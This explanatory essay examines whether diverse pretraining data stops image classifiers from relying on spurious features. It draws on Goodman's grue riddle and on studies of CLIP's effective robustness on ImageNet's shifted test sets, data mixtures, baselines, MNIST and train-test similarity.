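# Does diverse pretraining data stop models from relying on spurious features?

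## Grue, spurious features and what it means for data to cover a condition

Machine-learning models learn rules from examples. To build an image classifier, engineers adjust a model until its answers match the labels on a set of photographs. Many different rules will match the same labels. One may use the intended feature, the property the label ought to depend on, such as an animal's shape. Another may use a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, such as the field behind the animal. Both rules fit the training photographs equally well, so telling them apart requires photographs of the animal in a different place.

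Mistakes of this sort are common. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes models that labeled a picture of only green pasture "ox", and one that labeled a picture of a ski mask and mountains "ski". On man-made objects, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors of the best models in the study.

Varied training data seems to help. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested them under many kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Training on a more diverse dataset was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but some models trained on a hundred times the usual amount of data became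 no more robust. It isn't obvious why diversity should help, because any finite dataset, however varied, fits some rules that fail on other data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1946.

### Goodman's emeralds

Suppose a gemmologist has examined a great many emeralds before some future time *t* and found every one of them green. The notebook seems to support the generalization "all emeralds are green". Goodman now defines a new word. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald in the notebook is grue as well as green, so the same entries support "all emeralds are grue", and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* spells out, they support it to exactly the same degree. Yet the two generalizations disagree about the first emerald that anyone examines after *t*. By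 one it will be green, by the other blue. (No stone has to change colour for this to work. The later emeralds would simply be blue ones.)

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it depends on the language one starts from. He defined a second word, "bleen": blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" would be the word with the date in it. Since neither the observations nor the form of the words favours green over grue, something else must. Goodman proposed entrenchment, a word's record of use in past predictions. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) reports that, seventy years on, no solution has won wide acceptance.

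Counting the rules that fit a set of data shows that most of them, like grue, are not sensible. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, take functions that send each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Suppose a learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The obvious function that fits is *x* itself, which sends 0 to 0. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), reduced to its remainder on division by 19, also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0, so a learner that weighted them all equally would have learned nothing about 0.

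When several rules fit the data equally well, a learner chooses among them by its inductive bias, which is its preference for some rules over others. Every learner that predicts new cases better than chance has a bias that happens to suit the problem. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the weights that training starts from.

### The same riddle for a trained model

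The construction carries over directly. Let *f* be the intended rule and *S* the set of conditions that the training data covers. Define a second rule:

*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* is in *S*, and some other answer if *x* is outside *S*.

The two rules agree on every example from *S*, so adding more examples from *S* does not help distinguish them. A grue-like alternative is a rule, like *f′*, that agrees with the intended rule on all the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Underdetermination means that the training data fits several rules that disagree on new cases.

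*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version of the grue problem with cats and dogs. In every training photograph, the top-left pixel happens to be red. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does so when that pixel is red and swaps the answers when it is not. The swapping rule is nearly as easy for a network to represent. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn it, but the training data did not exclude it, so that confidence must come from a belief about the network's inductive bias.

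Backgrounds are less reassuring than pixels. Take a classifier that must tell cows from camels, and suppose that every cow in its training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. Consider only the animal and the ground. There are four combinations, the data covers two of them, and so four rules fit:

| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal's shape (the intended rule *f*) | "cow" | "camel" |
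| Go by the ground | "camel" | "cow" |
| Answer "cow" if there is a cow's shape or grass | "cow" | "cow" |
| Answer "cow" only if there is a cow's shape and grass | "camel" | "camel" |

The rule that goes by the ground is the *f′* that reverses *f* everywhere outside *S*. It only requires checking for grass, which may well be easier to learn than the difference between two animals, whereas the alternative in the emerald example seems contrived. One correctly labelled cow on sand rules out two of the four rules, and a correctly labelled camel on grass rules out one more, leaving only *f*. These two images are enough only because the example has two features. Real photographs also differ in season, lens, distance and much else, and each of these differences can create new alternatives.

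### Cases that never occur and cases that rarely occur

Most discussions of cows on grass describe a correlation, which is weaker than strict underdetermination. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) imitates the cow problem with synthetic numbers, with *most* cows on grass and *most* camels on sand. The ground matches the animal with a probability of 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the source of the data. At 0.97, about 300 of every 10,000 pictures would show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Classifying by ground gets all 300 wrong and classifying by shape gets them right, so the data favours shape, the intended rule. In strict underdetermination, these distinguishing cases never occur, so the data favours neither rule.

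People confuse the two cases because models fail in both, but for different reasons. In the synthetic cow problem, the signal from the ground is a hundred times stronger than the signal from the animal, so the ground is much easier to learn, and using it alone gives 97% accuracy. A large network can also classify by the ground and memorize the 300 exceptions, which fits every training example but still fails on new cows on sand. Testing on new pictures from the same source will reveal this failure, because about 3% of them will also be exceptions. If the source has no pictures of cows on sand, testing on more pictures from it can't reveal the failure.

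Aaronson and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let ε be the error rate to tolerate on the test data, and let *r* be the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of the test data. Let *d* be the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. If *r* is above zero, then a number of training examples proportional to *d*/(ε*r*), times a logarithmic factor, is enough to ensure with high probability that every available rule that fits them all will err on at most a share ε of the test data.

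In the cow example, suppose mismatched pictures make up 3% of the training set and half of the test set, and nothing else changes. Then *r* is 0.03/0.5, or 0.06, and the learner needs roughly seventeen times as many examples as it would without the shift. If cows and camels never swap backgrounds in training, *r* is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing at any sample size. A positive *r* means that enough data would solve the problem, but it does not show whether a given network has enough, because the VC dimension of a modern network is far too large for bounds of this type to explain how well it performs.

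### Support

The support of a data distribution is the set of inputs that could plausibly come from it, however rarely. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, use this idea to divide distribution shifts into two kinds. An in-support shift changes only how often known kinds of input occur. In their example, 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The test data reverses the pattern, but every test picture is of a kind found in the training data. An out-of-support shift introduces inputs that the training distribution could not plausibly have produced, such as night photographs when all the training photographs were taken in daytime. Relying on a mere correlation hurts accuracy under in-support shifts. A rule that matches *f* on the whole support causes no errors under those shifts and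 can fail only under an out-of-support shift.

The word "plausibly" requires a judgment about which differences count as new, because no two photographs are identical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide real test sets by training another classifier to tell training pictures from test pictures, then using it to estimate how likely each test picture was to have come from the training distribution. This is workable, but the boundary then depends on which differences that classifier responds to. In Goodman's example, if the input includes the date of examination, every emerald examined after *t* lies outside the support. Likewise, if photographs are dated, every one taken after a model's training ends lies outside it. Without the date, a learner cannot represent "grue", so the choice of description rules out some alternatives before any data arrives.

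Aaronson and colleagues also prove a result that partly avoids this problem. For rules that depend on only a few features, the training and test data need to agree only on the features that the intended rule and the learned rule use. Everything else can change freely. Because the learned rule's features count too, the result does not cover a network that has come to depend on the corner pixel if that pixel differs between the training and test data, even if cats and dogs have the same shapes in both.

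### Pretrained models

Many current models are trained on two sets of data, which makes it harder to say what is new to them. Pretraining comes first and uses a large, varied collection such as LAION-5B, which pairs several billion web images with text. Fine-tuning then trains the whole model, or only its final layer, on data for one task.

Zero-shot use involves no training on task data. The user gives an image-text model such as CLIP a written description of each possible label, and the model picks the description that best matches the image.

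Whether an input is out of support depends on which dataset is meant. A cow on sand may lie outside the support of the fine-tuning data but well inside that of the pretraining data. Pretraining also sets the weights that fine-tuning starts from, so it can change the model's inductive bias on the new task.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary test data usually does better on shifted data too, so comparing shifted scores alone can be misleading. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One drops 5 points, from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on the shifted one. The other drops 14 points, from 0.90 to 0.76, but still has the higher shifted score.

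Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy on the shifted test beyond what baseline models with the same ordinary accuracy achieve:

effective robustness = acc₂(model) − β(acc₁(model))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a trend fitted to baseline models. For ImageNet, the trend is a straight line fitted to the rescaled accuracies of 78 models trained without any special measure for robustness. The line fits almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set. To finish the example with invented trend values, suppose baseline models with 0.80 on the standard test average 0.68 on the shifted one, and those with 0.90 average 0.79. The first model then has an effective robustness of 0.75 − 0.68 = 0.07, and the second 0.76 − 0.79 = −0.03.

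More data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which randomly removing training images lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The measure is therefore useful for separating the effect of data variety from that of quantity.

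Effective robustness can also make a model look better than it is. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test made of neighbouring video frames. But among models with the common ResNet-50 architecture, that training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. The networks beat the accuracy predicted by the trend largely because their ordinary accuracy was low, which made the predicted accuracy low too.

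### Three things diversity might do

We also can't tell from high effective robustness how the varied data affected the grue-like alternatives. Suppose a model trained on a large, varied collection labels cows on sand correctly, and a model trained only on the original photographs does not. The varied data could have affected the alternatives in three ways, and more than one may apply to the same model.

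Diverse data may have ruled out alternative rules, such as telling cows from camels by the ground they stand on. That rule no longer fits the data if the collection contains cows on beaches and camels in meadows. Recognizing a cow on sand is then unremarkable, because the model saw cows on sand in training.

Diversity may instead have changed which rule the learner prefers. The collection might have no cows on sand, but have horses on sand and in stables, and dogs on lawns and on sofas. For all these animals, the name goes with the shape and not with the surroundings. A learner that has come to rely on shape for them may do the same for cows, although every rule in the table still fits the cows and camels it was trained on. This would be more impressive but also more fragile, because it works only if cows resemble horses and dogs in the relevant way. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their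 counting argument applies to whole tasks as well as to single inputs.

Finally, diverse data may fail to rule out alternative rules that differ from *f* only in conditions the data doesn't cover. If a collection shows every animal on every kind of ground, but only in daylight, it fits both *f* and a rule that agrees with *f* by day and differs from it at night. If the test pictures were also taken in daylight, a model will score excellently whichever of the two rules it learned.

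An experimenter can often distinguish removal from a change of preference by taking the cows on sand out of the training data and retraining. If accuracy on cows on sand falls sharply, the model depended on those pictures. If it barely changes, something in the rest of the data made the learner favour shape. Alternatives that survive because the data doesn't cover the conditions that would rule them out are harder to deal with, since a new test can expose a particular one but always leaves other conditions untested.

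## CLIP on ImageNet's shifted test sets: which ingredient made it robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was among the first models to show large gains in effective robustness on several natural shifts at once. Its training data was far more varied than ImageNet, but CLIP also learned from captions instead of class labels, used a different training objective, and could classify without any training on ImageNet. Any of these differences might have produced the gains, so researchers began to separate their effects.

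### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two lists (the cosine of the angle between them as vectors) measures how well the picture and the caption match.

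Training runs on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch allows about 1.07 billion combinations of one image with one caption, and only 32,768 of them are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the rest. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ for a scale that the model also learns. Then

loss for image *i* = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

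This loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than any other caption in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two. Losses like this, which pull matching items together and push others apart, are called contrastive.

In zero-shot use, CLIP compares the picture with a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", using the same cosine similarity. The best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its labels. This matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

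### The shifted test sets

Most of the experiments use some or all of these five test sets:

| Test set | Pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by closely following ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed against random backgrounds, at unusual angles; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
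| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them |

ObjectNet most closely matches the cow-on-sand example because it breaks the usual link between an object and its setting. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R mainly change the style, so many of their images probably fall outside the support of a training set of photographs. ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift. Many studies leave out ImageNet-A because its images were selected for being misclassified by one model, which disturbs the usual trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

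Radford and colleagues used all five test sets, plus two sets of video frames. On average, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, suggests that a model that has never trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns found only in ImageNet. But the paper adds that the model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data shares with the test data. For example, if cows mostly stand on grass both on the web and in the test set, the model can still use the grass to identify cows.

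Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labels without changing the image encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and they found that almost all of the gain in effective robustness disappeared. So the features CLIP learned from the web could support either a robust classifier or a much less robust one, and fitting to ImageNet's labels produced the less robust one. Radford and colleagues did not know whether the extra 9.2 points came from spurious correlations.

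### Testing five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution it came from, the use of language in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They excluded size because experiments had shown that removing training images at random leaves effective robustness unchanged. Models trained on random subsets of one dataset all stay on the same trend line, and CLIP lies on a higher line than ImageNet models. If the number of images explained CLIP's higher line, CLIP-style models trained on a small fraction of the data should drop back to the ImageNet line. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, cite evidence that they don't. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models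 trained on 400 million. These results don't apply to collecting more images from new places, because that changes the mix of images as well as their number.

Testing the role of language required images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Fang and colleagues traced the pictures back and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. The result, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and for 94% of them the text contains the name of the class. They trained a CLIP model on the captions and ordinary classifiers on the labels of the same images. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

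| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

On ImageNet, the caption model scores about midway between the two classifiers. If captions made models robust, it should score clearly above the midpoint on the shifted sets. It scores slightly below the midpoint on three of them and about two points above it on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet advantage also appears in smaller subsets, so captions may help slightly with unfamiliar backgrounds, but the caption model is not nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

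Fang and colleagues tested whether the Flickr captions were too few or too poor for a model to learn much from them. They initialized the text encoder with weights from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set show extra robustness. For comparison, the researchers took an image encoder trained on the images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and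 averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The captions still supplied the labels for the second stage, but the model never learned from their wording.

The two remaining candidates, prompts and contrastive training, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, some padded with random words, effective robustness rose only when ordinary accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness.

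Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They based this partly on ruling out other causes, but the contrast between ImageNet-Captions and YFCC is direct evidence. Both sets consist of Flickr images, so the website can't explain the difference in robustness. ImageNet's creators gathered pictures for a fixed list of classes, while YFCC includes whatever people uploaded. The evidence is limited because the models in these comparisons had less than half the accuracy of the best CLIP model.

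### Mixing sources

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on each of six web sources: YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections of images paired with text, LAION and Conceptual Captions. No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches and those trained on Reddit did best on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 all six followed the same trend. If variety were all that mattered, combining several sources should beat using one.

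They then mixed YFCC and LAION in equal parts, 15 million pairs in total. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the two sources differ clearly, the mixture's effective robustness fell between theirs. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved the mixture's trend line smoothly from one source's to the other's.

A simplified model reproduces this. Suppose a dataset's two classes lie in opposite directions along a vector θ, with random noise around them. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding vectors for the ordinary and shifted test sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ their ratios of signal to noise. After rescaling, shifted accuracy is proportional to ordinary accuracy, with

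slope = cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / [cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁]

Each cosine measures how closely the training data resembles a test set. The number of examples scales both accuracies by the same factor, so it cancels out, which fits the results from random subsets. Mixing two datasets averages their vectors, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the mixture's slope lies between the slopes of the two datasets.

This result counts against the idea that diversity works only by ruling out bad rules. Any rule that fits both YFCC and LAION must also fit LAION, so adding YFCC can only shorten the list of rules that fit. If diversity worked only this way, the 30-million-pair mixture should have been at least as robust as LAION alone, but it was less robust. The proportions of the mixture seem to affect which rule a network learns. The argument isn't conclusive, because networks don't fit every training pair exactly and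 because effective robustness can fall while accuracy on the shifted set rises.

### Whether captions help after all

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute the claim that only the images matter. They analyse a simplified cow problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They represent the animal's appearance as a number centred on the label, with variance σ² of at least 1 because cows vary a lot. They represent the ground as a number that varies little and matches the label with a probability *p* close to 1. An ordinary classifier learns to rely on the ground because the ground is less noisy than the animal's appearance.

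A contrastive model weights features by how strongly they vary together across images and captions. In this setup, the animal gets a weight of 1 + σ² and the ground a weight of 2*p* − 1. When σ² = 1 and *p* = 1, the training data has no cows on sand, so nothing in it rules out classifying by the ground. The objective still shifts the model's preference toward the animal, which gets a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the ground. Because the ground keeps some weight, such a model would get about 31% of cows on sand wrong, ignoring other noise.

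Xue and colleagues describe a second way that captions can help. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, but a picture labelled "wolf" has a bare tree in the background and its caption mentions it. A contrastive model can learn from that caption that trees need not have leaves, while an ordinary classifier is trained only on the label "wolf". Both effects require captions that describe such details, and the theory predicts no gain from captions that only name the class. Flickr titles and tags may often be closer to bare class names, which could partly explain why captions did so little in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

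Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, got more mixed results. They labelled images by searching the captions for class names, then trained ordinary classifiers. These classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same source when that source was LAION or Conceptual Captions, but they were always less robust when it was YFCC. Fang and colleagues had nearly matched CLIP on YFCC, but their classifier had first learned from all the images, including those with no usable label.

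In experiments by Feuer and colleagues, captions also helped indirectly, as a way to select images. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random YFCC pairs scored 11.9% on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% on the shifted sets. With 2.2 million pairs whose captions matched a list of class names, the scores were 16.7% and 10.8%. They concluded that captions help mainly as this kind of filter. They also warned that when the loss function changes, trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones, a warning that applies to much of the evidence from 2022.

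These experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and later work has changed their conclusions only slightly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP with ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of photographs and drawings. CLIP was consistently a little more robust, but the classifiers also became more robust as the mixture grew more varied. This is evidence that captions contribute a little to robustness and the training data contributes more.

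In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which uses images without text, on the same 10 million images. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions did help with fine distinctions, such as telling car models apart, where CLIP led by 20.6 points. Liu and colleagues take the ImageNetV2 scores as agreeing with Fang and colleagues, but this is a weak test because ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift and both models had a final layer fitted to labelled data, a step that had removed most of the original CLIP's advantage.

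Two other studies are easy to misread as evidence in this dispute. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that more descriptive captions and more varied images within a class both help, but they measured robustness to some classes being much rarer than others in the training data. *AspectCLIP* (2026) reports that a modified training objective improves accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean higher effective robustness.

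### Whether ImageNet is a fair baseline

All the measurements of effective robustness above use ImageNet as the ordinary test. ImageNet resembles the training data of an ImageNet model, but not the training data of a model trained on YFCC or LAION. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ordinary test can reverse which models look more robust. They held out a test set from YFCC, labelled by matching captions to class names. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but models trained on ImageNet looked more robust when the YFCC test set was used instead. A model scores lower on a test unlike its training data, and low ordinary accuracy can inflate effective robustness, as it did for the networks trained to resist tiny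 changes to an image.

Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each training distribution. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction is

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*ₓ logit(*x*) + *w*ᵧ logit(*y*) + *b*

where logit(*x*) = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], and *w*ₓ, *w*ᵧ and *b* come from fitting the formula to about a hundred models, some trained on one dataset and some on mixtures. Effective robustness is then the model's accuracy above this prediction. Averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, CLIP's advantage in percentage points shrank as follows:

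| Zero-shot CLIP models | ImageNet only | Two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Downloaded from OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| Downloaded from OpenCLIP, trained on YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |

The two-test formula also fits much better. For ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in the rescaled scores, while the two accuracies together explained 98%. Some results differ from the averages, though. For example, the downloaded LAION models kept a 7.5-point advantage on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

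CLIP recognizes just as many sketches under either measure, but the second removes the part of its success that is predictable from its accuracy on ordinary web images. If those web images include drawings, accuracy on them partly reflects skill with drawings, so controlling for it removes some of the ability being studied. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the shifted sets may be familiar to models trained on so much of the web. Their method also requires knowing what a model trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose data is private.

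*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) kept ImageNet as its only baseline because the differences between models that it set out to explain appear against that baseline. It confirmed these differences across five architectures, and again found no extra robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. The right baseline depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to label sketches needs accuracy on sketches, whatever its source. The two-test results are more relevant to whether CLIP copes better with conditions new to it, and they give little sign that it does. On either measure, training data accounts for most of the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models.

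### What "diverse" could mean

Fang and colleagues called YFCC more diverse than ImageNet, but their experiments did not measure diversity. The two datasets differ in their range of subjects, how much pictures of one subject vary, and how people selected the pictures, so switching datasets changes all three at once. Nguyen and colleagues' results from mixing sources suggest that variety of sources is not the crucial property.

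In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) separately varied several properties of pretraining data, including the number and meaning of the classes, the diversity of the images, and the quantity of data. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them mainly on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Quantity mattered most, and the other properties had little effect. Pretraining on a quarter as many ImageNet classes, with four times as many images of each, made no difference. This may not conflict with the finding that size does not affect effective robustness, because that finding comes from models trained on one dataset, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of pretraining before a separate round of fine-tuning. Because they studied fine-tuned models, their result doesn't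 settle which property of web data helped zero-shot CLIP. The web data may simply have contained many sketches and paintings of the same objects, so that CLIP had already been trained on images like those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

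## CLIP retrained without drawings

CLIP's developers had raised this possibility in the paper that introduced the model. They warned that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and relies instead on a training set so large and varied that any test image should resemble something in it. They called this "a naive assumption" and gave an example where it fails.

### Handwritten digits

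MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP labelled 88% of them correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a simple method that learns one weight per pixel for each digit. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, but its developers found almost no images resembling MNIST digits when they searched the training data.

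The comparison slightly favors the logistic regression, because it was trained on MNIST's labelled digits and CLIP was not. Guessing would score about 10%, so CLIP must have learned a good deal that transferred from printed numerals and whatever handwriting was in its training data. Still, CLIP classified the digits less accurately than a linear model, despite having matched a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

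If bigger web datasets steadily covered more conditions, MNIST accuracy should have risen along with everything else. For some years it didn't. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EVA-CLIP-18B*, list zero-shot accuracies, in percent, for several large models of the same type as CLIP:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 85.7 | 95.7 | 40.3 |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | 80.4 | 92.8 | 71.6 |
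| InternVL-C | 83.2 | 95.7 | 80.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 83.8 | 95.7 | 83.0 |
| DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 85.8 |

All five beat the original CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet but fall short of its 88% on MNIST. BASIC-L is the oddest case. According to *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), which introduced it, the BASIC models beat CLIP models that use similar compute on 13 of 17 datasets, and MNIST was their worst. SigLIP, a later model of this type, roughly equals the original CLIP on MNIST, with 88.6% in *MIEB* (2025), a broad benchmark of image models.

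The prompts may explain some of the low scores. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) prompted a small CLIP model with "a photo of a" and the name of the digit, and it scored only 21.6% on MNIST. Replacing the name with a one-sentence description raised the score to 32.7%. So a low score can come from unfamiliar images, from captions that describe them badly, or both.

Models that answer questions in words can do better. Mesabah and colleagues tested three older ones on 1,000 digits. Qwen-VL Max scored 94.4%, GPT-4o 91.5% and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2 11B 59.3%. We can't tell from these scores whether the better models transfer more from other images or trained on more handwritten digits. To find out, researchers need to control the training data, which outsiders can do for CLIP-type models but not for GPT-4o.

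### Removing the closest matches

CLIP may do well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R because the web is full of similar pictures. Its training data could even contain copies of the test images. CLIP's developers searched the data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets and found them for an average of 3.2% of the images in a set. They estimated that these copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any test set, but training images can also help without being copies.

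Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined similar images as well as copies. They used LAION-200M, the roughly 200 million image-text pairs left after they removed duplicates from a LAION collection. They measured how alike images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP encodings, which reflects both content and style. CLIP did better on test images that were more similar to the training data. It recognized 35% of the test sketches with no close match in the data, and up to 69% of those with near-copies.

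They then asked how CLIP would do if its data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image *t*, let *s*(*t*) be its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. The researchers deleted every LAION image *x* for which

similarity(*t*, *x*) > *s*(*t*)

for any *t* in the test set. They also added ImageNet's own training images, with simple captions, so that the closest match to each test image was exactly as close in both collections. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on what remained. Accuracies are in percent:

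| Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| 5.7 million closest to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| 12.4 million closest to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

The losses are small. By the trend for ImageNet models, a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the model trained without the closest sketches scored 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues inferred that close matches explain little of CLIP's success, and that CLIP learns features that generalize better because its training data is large and diverse.

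The researchers removed only the pictures that most resembled the test images, so the experiment is only partly like removing the cows on sand and retraining. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and less similar dogs. After the pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still held 8.9 million images that came within 10% of the cutoff, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet's training set. The researchers expected these 8.9 million images to strongly influence CLIP's accuracy.

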